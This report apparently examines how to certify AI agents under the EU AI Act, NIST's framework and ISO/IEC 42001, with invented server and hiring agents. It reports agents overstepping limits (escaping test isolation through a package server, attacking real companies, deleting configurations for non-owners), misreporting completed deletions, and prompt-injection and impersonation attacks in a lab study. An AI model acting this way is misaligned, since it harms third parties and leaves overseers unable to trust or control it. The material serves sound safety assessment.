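# Certifying safe use of AI agents under the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

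## AI agents, privileged access and what a certificate certifies

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, calls tools and carries out several steps towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and screen job applications, and an agent can do little of this without logins to mailboxes, cloud servers or payment systems. Companies that hand over such logins, and their customers, usually want someone to attest that the arrangement is safe. An assessor can turn to three documents: the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These are different kinds of document, and all three were written for AI systems in general, not for agents.

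### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it, called scaffolding, turns that text into actions. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs a request to use one tool with specific values, such as listing the files in a certain directory. The scaffolding runs the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model for its next request. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or the scaffolding reaches a set limit.

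The record works as a short-term memory. Many agents also save notes to a file or database and load them in later sessions, so a mistaken note from March can affect an action in June. Tools that reach other computer systems need credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens), which the scaffolding presents whenever the model's output calls for such a tool. The receiving system checks that the credentials are valid, but it often has no check for whether the request came from a person or from a model's output.

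Official descriptions match this picture. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, says an agent typically includes at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools. It also allows for larger systems in which software coordinates several sub-agents. "Super Intelligence" has been the US government's word for AI since an executive order of autumn 2026, according to a footnote in OCC (2026), from the regulator of US national banks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and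 a language model alone, and autonomy as a matter of degree, from confirmation of every action to no confirmation.

Two invented agents serve as examples. The server agent works for a software company, where it reads logs, restarts services, installs updates and deletes old files on cloud servers. The hiring agent works for a retailer, where it reads applications, ranks candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. Real agents do both kinds of work, and Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share a basic pattern in which a language model calls tools. The same model, inside nearly identical scaffolding, could therefore run both. The two agents differ in their tools, their credentials and the people they affect.

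Companies often build agents on models made by other companies. EU law treats the model and the agent separately and gives the supplier of each its own duties. A safety report on the model helps an assessor evaluate the model, but it doesn't show which servers the agent can reach.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

Privileged access means credentials that let their holder read, change or delete things an ordinary user cannot. Suppose a disk is filling up, and an engineer asks a chatbot what to delete. If the chatbot names the wrong directory, the engineer may notice before typing the command. If the server agent makes the same mistake while doing the task with an administrator's credentials, it deletes the directory. If that directory held the only backups, the agent cannot restore them.

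Damage from the hiring agent is harder to notice. A recruiter can overrule a poor ranking on their screen, but if the ranking triggers a rejection email, it has already affected the candidate, who will probably never find out that anything went wrong. The agent's read access can also cause harm, because its login opens every applicant's file and it can copy anything it reads into a message.

The OCC, a US bank supervisor, tells its examiners that they may classify risk by the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank has given the system, rather than by technical sophistication. On this view, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The corresponding safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current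 task needs. NIST, the NSA and CISA put it first among their technical controls.

A server agent poses very different risks with read-only credentials than with an administrator's credentials, even if the software and version number are the same. A certificate that names the software but not the credentials therefore omits much of what determines the risk.

### What a certificate attests

Certification is part of conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. According to *Conformity assessment*, an overview by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), these requirements can come from a standard, a regulation or a contract. Before an assessor can certify that a product is safe, someone must write down what "safe" means as requirements that the product could fail to meet.

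The maker, a customer or an independent body can do the checking. The maker can check its own product and issue a declaration of conformity, and PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists two standards for such declarations. A customer can also check, as when a bank sends its own security team to examine the server agent before buying it. If an independent body checks the agent and is satisfied, the result is certification, a written attestation that the agent meets stated requirements. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) considers a testing laboratory independent if it has no interest in the supplier and no interest as a user of the thing it tests. ANSI recommends outside testing where the risks of non-compliance are high, as they clearly are for an agent with an administrator's credentials, or where the supplier or customer wants more confidence than either can provide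 alone.

Certification goes beyond testing by comparing test results with a requirement. A laboratory might run the server agent through 500 simulated maintenance jobs and report that in four of them it deleted a file it should have kept. A certifier then checks whether the requirement allows four such errors. According to the overview in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the maker, the customer or an outsider can test or inspect and report the results, but only an outsider can certify.

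Certifiers also follow different rules depending on what they certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 17065 covers products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17024 covers persons. All three bind the certifier. ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* explains that standards in this series set requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The requirements for what is being certified come from elsewhere.

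What a buyer can conclude from a certificate depends on what was certified. In July 2026 Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door readers, obtained a certificate for its AI management system. An accredited outside body examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices, and the scope covered the AI in its main product lines. As Lagonsin (2026) points out in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, the standard concerns how an organisation governs AI, not how well an individual product performs. A hospital that buys one of the readers can infer that Suprema manages AI in an orderly way, but it needs a test of the reader to learn how often the device opens the door to the wrong person.

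For the server agent, a management-system certificate would attest that the software company has a working process for deciding which credentials its agents receive. That process could be sound while this particular agent still holds a key it should not have. A product certificate comes closer because someone examines the agent itself, but it normally covers the agent as its maker supplies it, and the customer chooses the credentials afterwards. Certifying a person would mean examining the engineer who supervises the agent, not the agent itself. Although the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 deals with AI, Quality Magazine describes it as regulating AI as an aid to certifiers, for instance in monitoring examinations.

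### Who vouches for the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations, so a company that wants a certificate has to hire a certification body. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a certification body is competent, stops such a body from selling certificates to any company that asks. ISO assigns accreditation to independent bodies, most of which work at national level. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a sales listing for ISO/IEC 42001, pairs the British certifier BSI with the accreditor UKAS, and Bureau Veritas with the French accreditor COFRAC. New certifiers are still entering the field. The US advisory firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2026, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

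Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Two international associations organised these evaluations, one for laboratories and inspection and one mainly for certification, until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026. Its members recognise each other's accreditations across borders under a single arrangement. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members.

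An accreditor can establish that a certifier competently checked what a standard requires, and other accreditors can confirm that the accreditor did its job, but none of them can add a requirement that the standard lacks. If a standard has no criterion for how much access an agent may hold, even a properly accredited certificate will not cover that access.

### The three instruments

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is part of the EU's product-safety legislation, so its heaviest duties fall on whoever puts a system on the market, with others for those who use it at work. Those duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall under one of the uses or products the Act lists and must meet its strictest requirements short of a ban. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's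 *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, dates that regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, days before the deadline. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the EU statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. An assessor who examines a high-risk agent before the relevant date is measuring it against rules that do not yet apply.

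NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, produced at the direction of Congress and released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, in any sector, that build or use AI. The framework helps organisations rank and manage risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance", leaving the organisation, its sector or its regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. Users of the companion Playbook may adopt "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like. This makes the framework adaptable but gives a certifier no fixed requirements to check against. NIST does not certify organisations or products against it, as the compliance-software vendor Modulos states. NIST is revising the 2023 text, according to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

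ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but accredited bodies do certify organisations to it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it on 18 December 2023, and IEC (2023) calls it the world's first AI management-system standard. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, and it applies to organisations that use AI products as well as those that provide them. Both the retailer with the hiring agent and the agent's maker could therefore seek a certificate. Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that any organisation may use the standard as a template, while one that wants the certificate must follow its clauses.

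### Old definitions, new systems

The AI Act does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's official help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks) are sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for both apply. The page also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In the United States, NIST took up agents in a separate programme, three years after the framework. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST promises research, guidelines and industry-led standards for systems that can now work on their own for hours.

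Nannini and colleagues show that an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the missing definition of an agent matters less than it might seem. They regard the omission as deliberate, since a law that regulates AI systems by what they do needs no amendment each time engineers find a new way to build them. They also cite a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". So the Act may clearly cover the server agent and still give an assessor no criterion for judging its administrator's key.

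The question for each instrument is therefore whether it lets an assessor say that a specific agent, with specific credentials in a specific setting, is safe to use. The agent is a particular combination of model, scaffolding and tools, so swapping the model means the question has to be asked again. The credentials are a list of permissions that an administrator can change in a minute. The setting includes the servers or job applicants the agent affects, and whoever is available to stop it. "Safe" has to mean meeting a set of requirements that the agent could fail.

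## Listing what the agent can do and how it could cause harm

The assessor first writes an action inventory, which lists the agent's tools, credentials, possible actions, connected systems and affected people. Nannini and colleagues put this step before classifying the agent's architecture, because a provider's legal duties depend on where the agent operates, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. The inventory is just as necessary for safety testing, because testers are likely to miss harmful actions that it omits.

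### Building the inventory

The figures for the two example agents are also invented. The server agent has administrator rights over its company's whole cloud account, including the backups, and it reads and writes support tickets and mail. It completes 400 tasks a day, 12 of which change production systems (the live systems that customers use). The hiring agent handles 300 applications a week and has logins to the applicant database, the recruiters' calendars and one mailbox.

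The server agent's credentials are a better starting point for an assessor than its job description. The job description accounts for 12 production changes a day, but the credentials would allow one during any of the 400 tasks, as well as actions that no task has ever needed, such as creating a second administrator. The assessor therefore exports the list of permissions from the cloud account and works out which of the agent's tools could use each one.

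| Possible action | Credential | Reversible? | Connected systems | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs, tickets and mail | Log, ticket and mail logins | A leak is not | Log store, ticket system, mail server | Customers and staff named there |
| Restart a service | Cloud administrator | Yes, after an outage | Production servers | Customers using the service |
| Install an update | Cloud administrator | Usually, if the old version still exists | Production servers, public software repositories | Customers using the service |
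| Delete files or backups | Cloud administrator | Only with a copy outside the account | Cloud storage | Customers, the company |
| Create accounts, change permissions | Cloud administrator | Yes, but not what the new account did meanwhile | Whole cloud account | Anyone with data in it |
| Send mail, answer tickets | Mail and ticket logins | No | Outside mail systems | Recipients, people the message mentions |
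| Edit its own notes and instructions | Access to its own files | Yes, if earlier versions exist | The agent's later sessions | Anyone a later task affects |

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on circumstances beyond the action itself. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, but the server agent can delete the backup with the same credentials. The assessor should mark deletion as irreversible unless a copy is stored where those credentials do not work.

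Some tools have no finite list of actions. A shell, for instance, runs any command the agent sends it, so the assessor records what the shell's user account can read, change and delete. The assessor also records what each connected system can itself reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test machines that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal server for software packages. That server could reach the internet, and the agents under test found a way to send requests through it. A list of the machines' direct connections would not have included this route to the internet.

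The hiring agent's inventory lists fewer systems but more affected people. The agent has no administrator rights, but every week it sends emails that can't be unsent to people who never chose to deal with an agent. The list of affected people should also include applicants who lose an interview because the agent ranked someone else too high.

### Instructions from the wrong people

The most detailed evidence on how working agents fail comes from a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). It gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and a shell. Each agent had an owner, the person with administrative control over it. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them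 failures, and five attempts that did not work as planned. The researchers were looking for examples, did not estimate failure rates, and left some unsuccessful attempts out of the record. The study can therefore show an assessor that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

Several of the failures began with prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. The agent followed them and tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and sent email without permission.

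The agent refused all of the cruder attempts by another researcher, who hid orders in encoded text and in images or disguised them as system commands. An agent that resists well-known tricks may therefore still obey a patient attacker who first gets it to trust a document.

The weakness also occurs in finished products. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that would have let an attacker extract a company's mail, calendar entries and documents while the assistant answered an employee's question. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Hansen (2025), who testified to the US Congress for Google, called protection against such attacks "an ongoing process". Both example agents are exposed to these attacks. Anyone who can write to the support address can get text to the server agent, and every CV that the hiring agent reads comes from someone who stands to gain from a higher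 ranking.

An attacker does not need to hide anything if the agent obeys anyone who asks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, provided the requests did not look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, one agent gave them a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but handed over the full email that contained it, along with bank details.

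A researcher impersonated the agent's owner by adopting the owner's display name. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent compared the account number and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access at the researcher's request.

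The server agent could make the same mistake without being tricked. Suppose a salesperson who has no access to the customer database opens a ticket asking for an extract. The agent does have access, so the database's permission check succeeds. The inventory therefore needs another column listing who may instruct the agent to take each action. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to this kind of misplaced trust. Chu classified the papers alone, so the uniform result may partly reflect how they were classified, but it is consistent with the laboratory cases.

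### Harm within permitted rights

An agent can do damage with permissions its owner meant it to have. One researcher in Shapira and colleagues' study asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting mail. After the researcher pressed it and confirmed twice, the agent wiped its entire local mail setup, which the owner then had to reinstall by hand. The researcher was not the owner, so this agent was a confused deputy too. But a better identity check would not be enough to prevent such a disproportionate response, since the owner might have made the same request.

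Other agents wasted computing resources. One, which a researcher had asked to watch a file, started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text. That many tokens cost little, but a server agent that kept renting machines this way could run up a large bill.

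Chu notes that a combination of individually authorised actions can also cause harm. The server agent is allowed to clear logs to free disk space and to restart a crashed service, but doing both during a break-in can destroy the investigators' evidence. The hiring agent is allowed to send rejections, and each email may look fine on its own. If it ranks applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones for weeks, someone would have to compare several hundred results to see the harm.

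### Actions beyond the task

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. These tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The OpenAI case was the only one of the four in which the models broke through working isolation controls. In July, OpenAI reports, they got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody had instructed them to attack either company. They were looking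 for answers to exercises, some of which may have had no solution. Of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they reasoned as if the grader were stricter than the one OpenAI used.

A maintenance ticket can also be impossible to complete, for example if it asks for a repair on a server the agent isn't authorized to access. The assessor needs to know whether the agent then stops or tries to get access another way.

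Models tested at Anthropic, Meta and Google could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misconfiguration had left access open in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into the third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

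In its July report, Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew that reading and added a fourth incident. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from mid-attack points, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found recklessness and reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the task continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

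Google's three incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one of them, used credentials it had found in public repositories in the other two, and stopped after identifying the companies as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google says that Gemini caused no damage and does not consider the behaviour misalignment. That is close to Anthropic's first reading, which the reruns did not support, so an assessor would want to know whether Google has done similar reruns.

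In a brief statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta acknowledged that a model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive.

Misconfiguration cannot explain every unsanctioned action by an agent. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took such action against real people and organisations. The runs included 19 of these actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model was deliberately given internet access in this test.

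All these agents were told to break into something, which the server agent never will be. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and nobody can estimate a failure rate for maintenance work from 10 runs in 122. The incidents matter to the inventory because Anthropic's prompts wrongly described the environment as having no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. Someone has to test what the server agent's machine can reach, because the agent's written instructions are not evidence of that.

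### False reports and faults that spread

The agent in Shapira and colleagues' study wiped its mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email on the mail provider's website, because the agent had removed only the local copy. The same agent later assured a researcher that it had deleted information about them. It had removed the names from its files, but they were still in the ongoing conversation.

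A false report about work on a server can go unnoticed for months. If the agent closes a ticket with the note "backup completed" but there is no backup, the company will not find out until it needs one. Checking all 400 daily tasks by hand is impractical, because at five minutes each it would take more than 33 hours a day. For each action, the assessor should therefore note where someone could check the result without relying on the agent's report.

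Faults can also pass from one agent to another. The agent with the planted constitution shared the link with other agents without being asked. In another experiment, a researcher posing as the owner told an agent a defamatory story about an invented person, and the agent mailed it to its whole contact list. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were meant to work separately left messages for one another on the package server. One paused after flagging an attack on Hugging Face as unauthorised in its reasoning, and another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

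Contact between agents sometimes helps. Shapira and colleagues also saw one agent warn another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two then agreed on a more cautious policy. An assessor should treat other agents as a source of instructions. The server agent works alone today, but if the company lets a helpdesk agent write tickets, that agent belongs in the inventory.

### The claim for the server agent

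With the inventory and the types of harm written down, the assessor can draft what the certificate would have to claim:

> This certificate covers the server agent, with the model, scaffolding, tools and credentials listed in the attached inventory, when it administers the company's cloud account and handles the company's tickets and mail. The following claims hold within the error limits set in the annex. (1) The agent takes orders only from tickets, and instructions in mail, logs, files or web pages do not change what it does. (2) It acts on a ticket only if the person who opened it has the right to order that action. (3) No action or combination of actions available to the agent can destroy data that the company cannot restore within four hours. (4) The agent uses no system, account or credential outside the inventory, even if it cannot finish a task without one. (5) When it reports a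 task as complete, the state of the system matches the report. (6) It does not accept instructions or credentials from other agents, or pass any to them, except where the inventory allows this.

The company chose the four hours, and a hospital might choose four minutes. The third statement is already false because the agent's administrator rights extend to the backups, so the assessor can refuse the certificate before running any tests. To get it, the company would first have to remove the agent's access to the backups or keep a copy of its data where the agent's credentials do not work.

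## Deciding which EU AI Act rules apply to the agent

The AI Act's requirements depend on how AI is used, so the assessor has to classify the agent first. The assessor checks, in order, whether the agent is an AI system, whether its use is banned, whether it is high-risk, whether an exemption removes it from that class, and whether people must be told they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed guidance. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and in September its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still listed the text as a draft. Two passages in the draft deal with agents, and both make it harder to exempt part of an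 agent from the high-risk rules.

### An AI system, but not a banned one

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both example agents meet this definition, and according to Nannini and colleagues, agents generally do. A fixed script that deletes log files older than 30 days does not make such inferences, so it would fall outside the Act even if it ran with the server agent's administrator key.

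Article 5 bans certain practices. For agents, the European Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and notes that developers may need to build in safeguards to comply. Neither example agent, as described, is close to violating these bans, but a new tool could change that. If the retailer added video interviews, for example, the assessor would have to check whether the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace applies. The European Commission's draft treats facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not typed text, so analysing the tone of a cover letter would not trigger that ban.

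Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Cooley explains that a provider can break these bans without intending such output if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An assessor should therefore check any agent that can use an image generator.

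### High-risk through a product or a listed use

An agent can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies if the agent is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. An agent that set the dose on an infusion pump would be an example. Neither the server agent nor the hiring agent is part of such a product.

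Article 6(2) applies if Annex III lists the agent's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that scores candidates from their CVs and produces a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

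The hiring agent does the same work, so it is high-risk. The retailer cannot change this by having a recruiter approve each ranking. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

The relevant entry for the server agent is point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. Under the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm to people or physical damage to property, and its user must be an organisation that an EU state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Cloud and data-centre companies can receive that designation. A system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre meets the first condition, but one that manages trouble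 tickets or serves only cybersecurity purposes does not.

The server agent is normally not high-risk, even if it works for a designated cloud company, because restarting services and deleting files do not protect anyone from hazards such as fire. It would be high-risk if the company connected it to the fire alarm or relied on it to shut down overheating machines.

The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system used only for convenience, optimisation or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

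A maker may not know whether a customer has been designated as critical, because the customer doesn't have to disclose this. The Commission's draft leaves makers and customers to resolve the problem themselves. The maker can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, or a designated customer can require compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

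A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission gives scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications by email as examples of narrow procedural tasks.

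The retailer's hiring agent also books interviews, but splitting it into a ranker, a scheduler and a mailer would not exempt the last two under the European Commission's draft. The draft treats several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. This includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" where those actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduler that the retailer bought separately, and that feeds nothing into the ranking, could still qualify for the exemption.

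The draft's other passage on agents is broader because it denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. It also cites paragraph 72, on evaluating natural persons, although the rule on agents is in paragraph 75. This looks like careless drafting, and the version with the condition fits the rest of the document better. But until the Commission settles the wording, a provider that claims the exemption for one component of an agent is taking a legal risk.

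The ranking component also fails to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, which never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. The component does this when it predicts which of 300 applicants will do well in a job.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to Cooley, the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simplified form. If a vendor says its recruitment agent is exempt, the retailer will be able to look for the entry and then ask for the written assessment.

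### Transparency duties

The last check covers the transparency duties in Article 50, which apply to agents that interact with people or generate content, whether or not they are high-risk. These duties include telling people they are dealing with AI and marking generated content so that software can recognise it. The hiring agent writes to applicants and the server agent answers tickets, so both are covered. For the server agent, these are the only positive duties the procedure identifies.

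### Purpose counts, access does not

Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, so swapping the two agents' credentials would not change how either is classified. The hiring agent is high-risk, and so falls under the Act's strictest rules short of a ban, even though it has no administrator rights. The server agent is not high-risk, even though it can delete all of its company's files and backups. Its provider does have to make sure that people who open tickets know they are dealing with AI. The draft guidelines also exclude components that prevent only non-physical harm from the infrastructure category, and the loss of a database is normally non-physical harm.

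There is a case for drawing the line this way, since the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant cannot see the ranking, did not choose the agent and has no contract with its maker. The software company chose its server agent, can limit its credentials, and bears much of the loss if something goes wrong. But the argument is weaker when the servers hold other people's data, such as a clinic's patient records, because the patients had no more say in the choice of agent than the applicants did.

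The legal definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes. A provider could therefore state in its instructions which credentials the agent may hold, and the assessor could check the installation against those instructions. But the classification rules don't require the provider of a low-risk agent to do this, and broader instructions wouldn't change the agent's class. The assessor can therefore use a "not high-risk" classification to identify which legal duties don't apply, but can't use it to judge how much damage the agent can do.

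### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

Other EU laws apply to agents outside the high-risk class. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is the most relevant to the server agent's problems. It covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products on the EU market, together with any remote data processing they need to function. Manufacturers must design these products securely, protect them against unauthorised access, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones during a support period. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

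How far this helps depends on where the agent came from. If the software company bought the server agent as a program to install, the maker has to meet these requirements. An agent that the company built for itself and never sold is not on the market, so the law does not apply to it. The law also mostly excludes agents that exist purely as online services, unless they support a product. Nannini and colleagues add that if a coding agent's output goes into products that the company sells, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to that code, because the law governs the product that contains it, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

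Even where it applies, the law mainly aims to keep attackers out. It supports the draft certificate's first claim, that planted instructions don't change what the agent does, because a flaw that lets an outsider steer the agent is a security vulnerability. It gives much less support to the claim that no available action can destroy data the company cannot restore. When the server agent deletes a backup with a valid key, there is no unauthorised access, and the manufacturer did not issue the key. The law's requirements also don't cover an agent that reports a failed task as complete.

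### Who counts as the provider

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so if the retailer builds its own hiring agent, it has the duties of both provider and deployer, even without selling the agent. It must classify the agent before entering any real applicant's file, even in a trial.

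Many vendors offer agents without a specific purpose, such as an assistant "for every department". The European Commission's draft treats such an agent as high-risk if the sales material, contracts and manuals present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not change this if the product page shows the agent sorting CVs. The assessor therefore has to read the advertising as well as the manual. Administrator access alone does not make the server agent high-risk, but if its maker also advertises it for hiring, it counts as high-risk even at a company that uses it only on servers.

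A deployer can also turn into a provider. Article 25(1) lists three ways, which the retailer could meet as follows:

| What the retailer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Buys a high-risk hiring agent and puts its own name on it | The retailer takes on the provider's duties |
| Makes a substantial modification to that agent, which remains high-risk | The retailer takes on the provider's duties |
| Buys a general office assistant that is not high-risk and sets it to rank applicants | The assistant becomes high-risk, and the retailer takes on the provider's duties |

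Companies are most likely to trigger the last row by accident, because the change may require only a new instruction and a login to the applicant database, with no lawyer or engineer involved. By contrast, if the software company buys a ticket-answering agent and gives it administrator rights over the cloud account, it does not become a provider under any of the three rows, because the agent was not high-risk before and its new purpose is not on the high-risk list. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle harder cases.

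### Rules for the model underneath

The Act places separate duties on the provider of the general-purpose AI model that the agent runs on. These duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or designated by the European Commission. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether it is designated. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise when others use their models in agents.

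A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists possible sources of systemic risk in its safety and security chapter. These include a model's ability to operate autonomously and plan over long periods, as well as the conditions in which it runs, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. The safeguards the Code suggests include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify a model and tools for monitoring incidents.

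This gives the assessor useful documents to request, but they describe the model across all its uses. OpenAI or Anthropic can test what a model does with a shell, but neither would normally know that one customer's shell has rights over the backups. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen such knowledge gaps between the model's maker, the agent's maker and the deployer.

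### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

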